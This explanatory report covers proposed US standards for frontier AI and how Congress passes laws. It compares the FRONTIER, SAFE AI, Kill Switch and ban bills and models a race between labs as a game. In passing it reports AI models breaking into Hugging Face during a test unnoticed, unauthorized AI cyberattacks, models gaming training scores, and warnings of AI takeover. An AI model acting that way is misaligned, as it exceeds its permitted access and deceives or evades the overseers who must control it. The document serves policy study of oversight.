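# Government standards for frontier AI, and whether legislatures can act before a crisis

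## What a standards regime for frontier AI is, and how Congress passes a law

In September 2026, 107 Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to cancel a seven-week recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). Johnson refused, and the House recessed until after the November elections. The issue was whether a legislature can set safety rules for the most capable AI systems before a crisis forces it to. The answer depends partly on which rules and which crisis are meant, and partly on how a bill gets through Congress.

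### Five kinds of requirement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. A program that only reads X-rays would not count. Because the most capable models keep changing, laws often define frontier AI by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^26 operations. Today's frontier models solve complex, multistep problems on their own, and some have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorized, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

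A standards regime for frontier AI is a set of safety requirements, together with a body that checks compliance and consequences for failing to comply. People also use the word "standards" for many arrangements that lack one or more of those parts. To show how these arrangements differ, suppose a developer has just finished training a hypothetical model, Heron, and has found that it is very good at breaking into computer networks.

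A technical standard is a written method. It might specify, for example, how many times testers should try to make Heron attack a live network, and how often Heron may comply before it fails. The standard isn't binding on its own, so Heron's developer can follow all of it, part of it or none of it. Politicians who call for "safety standards" usually mean a technical standard that a law obliges companies to meet.

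A voluntary commitment is a promise that carries no penalty if broken. If the developer announces that it will test Heron and let outsiders assess the results, but then skips the outside assessment, it faces only bad press. The White House accord, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on September 29, 2026, consists mostly of such commitments. Its measures include assessments by internal and external auditors, which AP describes as voluntary.

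A transparency law makes disclosure compulsory. Heron's developer would have to publish its safety plan and report serious incidents. It would break the law by lying or keeping quiet, but not by having a poor plan. A developer also cannot disclose what it has not noticed. During a test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for roughly a week, according to a congressional letter described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

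An audit requirement subjects a developer to outside review, which might come from a government tester or from a private body called an independent verification organization. The value of the audit depends heavily on the standard the auditors apply. If they only compare Heron's developer with its own safety plan, the company can pass by keeping modest promises. The FRONTIER Act, one of the bills now under consideration, relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

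A license reverses the default, so Heron would stay on the developer's own servers until a public authority approved its release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would work this way, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That comparison has some basis, since in June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Lawmakers from both parties then wrote to ask what legal authority the department had relied on and what technical evaluations it had made, as Liccardo recounts in *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*. A licensing law would normally settle such questions in advance.

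Not all of these amount to a standards regime. A technical standard sets requirements, but nobody checks whether developers meet them. A voluntary commitment may include outside checks but no consequences for failing them. A transparency law does carry consequences, mostly for failing to disclose information. Audits and licenses come closer, as long as failing has consequences for the developer. Actual bills tend to combine these approaches. For example, the SAFE AI Act, a draft from three House members, would put government testers inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

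### Three meanings of "before a crisis"

People who agree that Congress should act before a crisis often mean different things. The strictest meaning is before any harm occurs, when legislators have only tests, forecasts and expert warnings to go on. It is too late for that with frontier AI as a whole, because the Hugging Face breach caused harm, though limited. Congress may still be able to act before any harm from particular dangers, such as an AI-run attack that takes down a power grid.

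Others use "before a crisis" to mean after a warning incident but before a catastrophe. In a September 2026 letter described by FedScoop, ten House members from both parties urged Congress to respond to "warning shots before true catastrophes occur". Acting at this point takes less foresight, but it depends on luck. The incident has to be bad enough to shift votes and mild enough to leave time to act. People also have to agree that it was a warning, and President Trump called the fears about AI a "hoax" the same week as the letter.

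The loosest deadline is to act before irreversible harm, meaning harm that no later law could repair, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI or human extinction. Solender reported in *Scoop* (2026) that current and former Anthropic researchers warned extinction could come within a decade. Under this deadline, Congress could act after a disaster that killed thousands and still be in time, but nobody can say beforehand when harm will become irreversible.

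The same law can therefore earn different verdicts. A statute passed in spring 2027 would come too late to precede any harm, but it would count as a response to a warning incident. Whether it came before irreversible harm would depend on how fast AI advances and when the statute took effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, for example, would start only after 18 months.

### One bill, step by step

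Suppose a House member introduces a bill that would require Heron's developer to submit to audits. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the stages that follow and notes that many bills do not go through them in order. No rule sets a timetable for the whole process.

The Speaker, on the advice of the House parliamentarian, refers the bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it and names one as primary. Referral is routine and quick, but an AI bill can touch commerce, science, national security and liability law, and each additional committee means another chair to satisfy. Chairs protect their committees' jurisdictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI for this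 reason.

Most bills stop in committee. Each committee receives far more bills than it can study, and the chair chooses which ones it takes up. A chair who dislikes the audit bill or has other priorities can block it by doing nothing. If the chair is willing, the committee may hold a hearing, at which agencies, companies and interest groups give their views, though a bill can advance without one. The more important step is the markup, a session at which members vote on amendments and then decide by majority whether to report the bill to the full House. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote. A hearing or markup takes hours or at most a few days, but a bill can wait months for one, or the entire two years of a Congress.

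The majority party's leaders control the House floor schedule and can keep the bill off it indefinitely, unless 218 members sign a discharge petition to force it out. If the bill has broad support, the leaders will probably use suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. Most bills that reach the floor are handled this way. For a more divisive bill, the Rules Committee, on which the majority holds nine of the thirteen seats, writes a special rule that sets the length of debate and the permitted amendments. The House debates that rule for about an hour, adopts it, and then passes the bill by a simple majority. Once the leaders decide to act, the floor stage is usually over in a day or two.

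A simple majority is seldom enough to pass a bill in the Senate. The quick route is unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. A senator places a "hold" on a bill by warning the majority leader of an objection in advance, so that the leader never asks for unanimous consent.

Without unanimous consent, supporters need cloture, the vote that limits debate. Sixteen senators must sign a motion, and two session days later three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 senators, must vote for it. Up to 30 more hours of debate follow before the final vote, which needs only a simple majority. Opponents can force this process on the motion to take up the bill and again on the bill itself, which together may take about two working weeks.

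A Senate vote to advance a bill does not pass it, even when the margin is wide. On November 9, 2026, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permitting and energy costs. Nine days later, when the law firm Crowell & Moring published *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Senate had yet to consider amendments or vote on passage. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majority in the next Congress at 56 senators. Unless the Senate changes its 60-vote threshold for advancing a bill, a frontier AI bill that every Democrat supported would still need four Republicans.

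Both chambers must then agree on identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts what the first one passed. If it amends the bill, the two can send versions back and forth or appoint a conference committee of members from both chambers to write a compromise. Neither chamber can amend that compromise, but either can reject it, and in the Senate it may need cloture again. This stage can take a day or last until the Congress ends.

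The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the President does nothing, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned for good, in which case the bill fails (a "pocket veto"). Overriding an ordinary veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Overrides are rare, so members usually try to accommodate the President much earlier in the process.

If the waiting periods in the rules were the only delay, a contested bill that had the votes could get from the House floor to a signature in about a month. Most of the delay in lawmaking comes from chairs or party leaders who have not yet chosen to move a bill. Few bills become law. Legis1, which tracks congressional activity, counts 274 laws from the previous two-year Congress and 101 from the first 534 days of the current one.

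### Recesses, lame ducks and the end of a Congress

A recess pauses a session without ending it, and pending bills stay at the stage they had reached, according to a Congressional Research Service guide to sessions and adjournments. The House calls its long breaks "district work periods", and members use them to meet constituents and, in an election year, to campaign and raise money. When the House left for its break in September 2026, it had been in session for 72 days that year and had 20 more voting days scheduled, according to Shutt's *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability*.

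A recess can also be cut short. CBS News reported in *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms* that Johnson offered to bring the House back on 48 hours' notice if the Senate moved legislation then before it, which included bills on college sports and permitting. The President can recall Congress too, as Harry Truman did in 1947 and 1948.

The lame-duck session falls between a November election and January 3, when the outgoing members, including those who have just lost their seats, still legislate. Congress has held one after every election from 2000 onward. These sessions have produced 49 regular spending acts and 26 stopgap ones, along with major legislation such as the annual defense authorization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024* (2026).

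Spending and defense bills are the standard examples of must-pass bills, which Congress expects to enact every year. In 2026 Congress was again under pressure to pass a spending bill, because stopgap funding for the government ran only to December 11 (Lee, *On the Hill*, 2026). Members try to attach other measures to must-pass bills because these bills will almost certainly become law. *Legislation Most Likely To Pass In Lame Duck Session* (Mangas, Bass and Frelinghuysen, 2024) describes how Congress then either treats each item as urgent or leaves it for the next Congress. In late 2026, supporters of tighter export controls on AI chips were trying to attach them to the year-end defense bill. A measure attached this way doesn't need its own floor time, but the decision to include it rests with the few leaders and committee members who negotiate the package. A long bill that creates a new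 regulator is probably harder to attach than a short one.

A bill that has not become law when a Congress ends dies. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. A sponsor who still wants the bill passed must reintroduce it in the new Congress, where it gets a new number and a new referral and starts over in committee, possibly under a different chair. The audit bill for Heron would have to start over even if it had cleared its committee and passed the House by a wide margin.

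In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government normally has a majority in the lower house and controls most of its timetable, so ministers can usually pass the bills they want and keep other bills from getting time. In the European Union, the Commission proposes nearly all laws, and both the elected Parliament and the Council of national governments must agree to the text. An unfinished proposal can continue after an election.

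## The case for binding national standards now

The people who want Congress to act now include members of both parties, several advocacy groups and the head of Anthropic. They disagree about what a law should contain, but most of their case rests on five claims. AI capabilities are rising quickly, and developers cannot guarantee control over what they build. Any company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Some of the possible harms are permanent, and a regulator takes months or years to build. If all five are true, waiting for clearer evidence is a mistake, because there may be no time left to build a regulator once the evidence is clear.

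California senator Schiff (2026) cited social media as a precedent in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. He wrote that Congress left social media companies to regulate themselves and that this approach failed.

### How well the premises hold up

The claim about speed has the most recent evidence. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its estimates. All the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster with the earliest estimate gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

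The same month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia reported the worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring.

These forecasts rest on less evidence than readers might assume from the numbers. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one lab. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also studied only one company, Anthropic. It found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, relays two doubts about that study. Anthropic redacted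 much of the data, so outsiders can't check the result. Anthropic's spending on computing has also grown even faster than its models' abilities, so that spending may explain the gains better than self-improvement does.

The doubt about money matters less for Congress, because a regulator has to deal with a more capable model whether AI or spending produced it. The cause matters more for predicting future progress, since spending cannot keep growing this fast forever, while AI that improves AI might not hit the same limit. The evidence supports the claim that progress is fast and possibly accelerating much better than it supports a forecast of any particular year.

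Developers are fairly open about the limits of their control. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI agents working together might seize the whole internet in as little as six months.

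None of this is quite an admission that control will fail. The July signatories wanted the means to slow down, not necessarily a law requiring it. Amodei still believes that companies can build AI safely. The Hugging Face breach is also ambiguous. OpenAI said it happened during an internal test that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Because the models were following instructions to hack, OpenAI's failure to keep them inside the test is better evidence of poor containment than of AI with aims of its own. But the case for standards needs only a serious chance of losing control, and an outside inspector might catch poor containment.

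On competition, Schiff sees too much profit motive and "too much of a collective action problem", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that spends longer on safety falls behind one that doesn't. One counterexample is Anthropic, which delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

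So a company can slow down alone, at least for six weeks, but Anthropic's other rules suggest that its willingness to do so is limited. It now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier away from research on future models for 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days for everyone. Anthropic could adopt the longer wait without a law, and its choice not to is decent evidence that competition limits how cautious a company will be. A US statute would solve this problem only among companies the US can regulate, and Amodei puts Chinese models at most six to 12 months behind.

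Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, so they cannot repair a permanent loss of human control, and they deter badly if the damage exceeds what the company could pay. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. A rule against harms like these has to apply beforehand to be useful. But the harms so far have been much smaller. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents the labs have disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damages above $1 billion. Slowing down also does permanent harm if faster progress would have cured people who die in the meantime. Irreversibility justifies acting on weaker evidence than usual, but the evidence can still be too weak.

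The least disputed premise is that a regulator takes time to build. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) writes that a requirement for government to clear each model before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would therefore first need the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* concludes that no independent market for private audits exists yet, and that government must do the checking until one develops. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than private auditors.

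That premise is also a problem for the people who rely on it. If a regulator takes two years to build and the danger is one year away, the regulator would not be ready in time even if the law passed today, though the length of the delay would depend on the bill.

### What the main bills would require

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the bill's three tiers of developers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years,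 would also have to write, publish and follow a safety framework and hire someone to audit their compliance every year. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would need a licensed independent verification organization to continuously assess whether their safeguards are good enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model may carry more danger and still pass. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Better training methods let developers get the same capability from less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring it back under the law.

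In November Trahan began reworking the bill, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, her version would expand incident reporting, add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and override only weaker state laws.

The SAFE AI Act would give government a much larger role. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on November 19, 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would put testers inside companies, let the Commerce Secretary block a model, and limit how quickly capabilities may grow. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 policy framework contains a different SAFE AI Act, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's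 measurement agency, would lead testing.

Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of the main bills to a true license. He announced it on December 3 as part of a larger safety package, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 is older than all of these. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the testing to the Energy Department, which already runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a ban on releasing a covered model unless the developer complies. However, a developer that cooperated fully with the testing could release its model without breaking the ban, even if the results were terrible. The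 department would have 360 days to propose a permanent system, and its options could include licensing and even nationalization.

The table sets three of these proposals beside the most restrictive bill before Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

| | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | SAFE AI Act (November 2026 outline) | Hawley-Blumenthal (2025) | Sanders-Casar ban (September 2026) |
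|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Over 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger developers | Frontier models; no bill text yet | Over 10^26 operations | At least 10^25 operations, adjusted yearly |
| **Who tests** | Developers, checked by private auditors | Government testers inside companies | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | New Department of Artificial Intelligence oversees safety rules |
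| **Can government block release?** | Only by emergency order, for imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary finds a model unacceptably dangerous | Yes, if the developer won't take part in testing | Yes, for all unreleased covered models during a pause; permanent ban on superintelligence |
| **Recursive self-improvement** | No specific rule, though audits reach internal use; Trahan's revision adds disclosure and audits | Limits on the pace of capability growth | Energy Department studies automated AI development | Restricts systems that could help create superintelligence |
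| **Penalties and liability** | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order; no new liability for harm | No bill text yet | At least $1 million a day | Fines and up to 20 years in prison for some reckless breaches |
| **Start** | Rules within 180 days; most company duties after a year | Most provisions after about 18 months | Testing within 90 days | Pause lasts until the department has staff and rules |

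### One model under SAFE and FRONTIER

Suppose that the developer of Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, is big enough for FRONTIER's top tier and that both bills are fully in force.

Under SAFE, government testers would already be inside the company when Heron finished training, so they would not have to rely on the company's published account of the results. The Commerce Secretary could block Heron if it looked unacceptably dangerous. The size of the improvement would also matter, because if Heron broke into twice as many test networks as its predecessor, it might exceed the growth limit even if nobody thought it dangerous enough to block.

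Under FRONTIER, the company would test Heron against its own risk thresholds, within minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department, and would then decide whether to release the model without needing any official's approval. It would have to publish a report on Heron's capabilities and risks by the time it released the model. The licensed auditor could see the company's unredacted records, but its next regular report might be six months away. If the auditor reported that Heron's safeguards were inadequate, Heron could stay on the market while the company had 14 days to tell the auditor what it planned to do about them and the auditor had seven more to give an opinion on the plan.

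Only an imminent catastrophic risk would change that. An auditor who found one would have 72 hours to refer Heron to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model for 45 days with a provisional order and for another 90 with a final one. Renewing the final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If Heron seemed likely to carry out 20 break-ins costing $100 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but the Secretary would have no grounds for an order because no single break-in would reach the threshold. SAFE and FRONTIER would probably treat an obviously catastrophic model in much the same way. They differ on models that are worrying but not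 an emergency, which would probably make up most of a regulator's work.

### Limiting how fast capabilities grow

SAFE's growth limits restrict how much better a model can be than the ones before it, whereas most AI bills deal with how dangerous a model is. The reasoning is that testers, security teams and lawmakers need time to learn what one model can do before a much stronger one appears, and that a large jump is risky partly because nobody has experience with anything like the new model.

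To enforce a limit of this kind, officials need a measure of capability, a baseline and a permitted increase. They might measure the length of the software tasks a model can finish, and allow that length to double no more than once every six months. A developer whose new model finished tasks four times as long would have to wait a year before releasing or using it. Choosing the measure is the hard part, because a model can improve slowly at software and very quickly at biology, and developers will be tempted to train models that score low on whatever the government measures.

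Amodei's proposed waiting period is simpler because it sets a delay and doesn't require measuring capability. A new model could not help build its successor for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a reactor. If AI-run research produced a new generation every 30 days, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations from roughly twelve a year to three. If each generation took 180 days, the same wait would cut the number from about 2 a year to 1.4. The true effect would be smaller in both cases, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. The rule would therefore barely slow today's development but would greatly slow a nearly automated loop.

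A growth limit would catch a sudden jump that came from buying more chips, but a waiting period would not. Neither satisfies people who think nobody should build such systems. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), AI safety experts object that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, renews the call for a ban.

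### Narrower bills, bans and charters

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is one of the narrowest proposals. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and they would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the bill covers it only if it also earned the operator at least $500 million the year before.

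Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill counts an incident only if it happens outside structured testing, and covers only systems offered to third parties. The breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

Several other proposals would each add one part of a standards regime. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring. These two bills would add some of the liability missing from FRONTIER, which protects licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe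 and creates no new right to sue developers. Senator Maria Cantwell has published a framework, not yet a bill, under which NIST would write safety standards and independent auditors would check models against them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

Sanders and Casar would go much further. Their bill would stop the training and modification of covered systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Superintelligence would remain illegal after that. The bill defines it as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). A pause like this would get around the problem of a slow regulator,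 since development would wait until the regulator was ready. But a future administration could easily extend the pause indefinitely by leaving the department understaffed. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans a narrower bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would regulate AI companies as well as their models. Her National AI Charter Act, also a framework rather than a bill, borrows from the oversight of national banks. Any AI company valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority, with reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) lists many conditions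 with little connection to catastrophic risk, such as union seats on boards and a ban on owning both AI systems and AI infrastructure. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is hard to tell how many businesses would need a charter.

### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, attacked Amodei's plan for reasons that many startup founders share. Le Pogam argued that if only companies with large legal teams can meet the rules, the biggest companies will write them and shut out smaller competitors. This suspicion has some basis in history. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and by August 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation.

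FRONTIER's sponsors reply that they designed the bill to leave startups alone. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill targets only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. The thresholds mostly support this. A developer that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an annual audit. If anything, the thresholds favor some newcomers, because the July text counts a developer as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* had already identified this gap in a June draft, citing Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as a well-funded lab that might not count as large for lack of revenue.

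Anthropic's draft bill suggests that an incumbent can also benefit by asking for lighter rules on itself rather than heavier ones on its rivals. The draft would cover only the biggest developers, including Anthropic, and the government would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could halt a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

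The objection has more force against licensing. An incumbent waiting for approval can keep selling its older models, while a startup whose only model is under review has nothing to sell until the regulator finishes. Jayapal's charters would be even harder on newcomers, because a company that reached $1 billion in value would need an act of Congress to continue, and established firms have far more lobbyists. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that the alternative, regulating how people use AI, can be just as onerous as regulating models, and often more so, though the burden does not fall on developers first.

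Le Pogam also complained that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Favoritism is a danger, but officials already have much of this power. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier releases using unspecified criteria. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* contrasts the June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 with the very different treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities. It asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the two fell out. FRONTIER would make its emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, and would require written reasons and court review. A company worried about arbitrary officials might reasonably prefer that to no law.

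### Whether an 18-month delay defeats the purpose

If the danger is as close as the AI Futures Project expects, a law that mostly takes effect 18 months later looks self-defeating. If the President signed SAFE on April 1, 2027, most of it would take effect around October 2028, well after the year in which the group expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers. A growth limit would not restrain developers before then, and might even speed up growth by giving them a reason to make their biggest jump before the deadline.

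The most demanding part of FRONTIER has a similar delay, though the bill looks quicker. If it became law on the same day, the Commerce Department would have until late September 2027 to write rules for licensing auditors. The largest developers would then have a year from the first license to hire a licensed auditor. Even if the department met its deadline and issued a license that day, a developer could lawfully wait until late September 2028, and the first assessment might not arrive until early 2029. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) uses delays like this to argue for the White House accord, which put evaluators inside the labs without rulemaking.

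The forecasts give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which means the chance that it won't is also 35 to 65%. If AI doesn't reach that level until 2030, a regulator that opens in October 2028 would still be useful. The late start is a good reason to shorten the timetable but a poor reason to pass nothing, because each month that Congress waits delays the opening by another month.

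Some powers could start much sooner. Hawley and Blumenthal would start testing within 90 days, and FRONTIER sets no waiting period for emergency orders. The Secretary could suspend a model on the first day, but would have little evidence for doing so. FRONTIER allows 180 days to set up incident reporting and a year before the first compliance audits are due. Until then, the Secretary would depend on CAISI's existing tests and whatever the companies chose to share.

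## The case for standards shared across companies and countries

A US law would leave foreign rivals free to race, so many supporters of standards want them to apply to every frontier developer at once. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules and include a way to verify that they were all slowing down.

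### Why neither developer slows down alone

Suppose Heron's developer has one serious rival. Each company can be careful, spending months on testing and security before it builds the next model, or it can race. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with the score for Heron's developer first.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Heron's developer is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
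| **Heron's developer races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies do best when both are careful. If only Heron's developer is careful, it scores 0, because it loses customers and the rival builds a dangerous model anyway. A developer that expects its rival to race will therefore race too, although it would much rather both were careful. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, both careful or both racing, and which one occurs depends on whether the developers trust each other to be careful. With these scores, Heron's developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful.

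A shared standard adds an inspector and a penalty worth 2 points for racing. If the inspector catches every violation, racing scores 1 against a careful rival and −1 against a racing one. Being careful scores 4 and 0 against the same rivals, so it is the better choice even for a developer that doesn't trust its rival. An inspector who catches only a quarter of violations still helps. The expected penalty is then half a point, and Heron's developer needs only 25% confidence that its rival will be careful.

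If nobody can verify compliance, the expected penalty is zero and the scores go back to what they were. A signed promise might still help a little by making the rival's caution more believable. But a company that means to race would sign too, since it risks no penalty by signing and might persuade the other company to slow down.

Inspection is also weak without penalties. Amodei compares outside evaluators in AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. Evaluators without penalties behind them could at least tell a careful company that its rival had started racing, which would limit how far the careful company fell behind.

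The assurance game is the optimistic version. If a company believes that the first to build superintelligence wins everything, it might score racing against a careful rival at 5 instead of 3. The game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which the company would race even if it were certain that its rival would be careful. Only an expected penalty above 1 point would change its mind.

Beliefs about the prize therefore matter a great deal. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a two-player race, including the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. In the model, any agreement is rational in fewer cases as the winner's advantage grows. President Trump seems to consider that advantage about as large as possible. He responded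 to Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### What the companies have asked for

AI companies were calling for coordination before the current alarm. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested the leading developers might agree to cap how much frontier capability grows each year. They also expected the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and it could find such projects by tracking computing and energy use. Companies would adopt parts of this system voluntarily, followed by individual countries. The three opposed an outright halt, partly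 because they thought enforcing one would take something like a global surveillance regime.

Anthropic revived the idea of a coordinated pause on June 4, 2026, in a report on AI that builds its own successors. It argued that if one company paused alone, it would mostly give the lead to those that continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* said the company gave few specifics about the "global coordination mechanism" it wanted. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from China's Fudan University, notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion.

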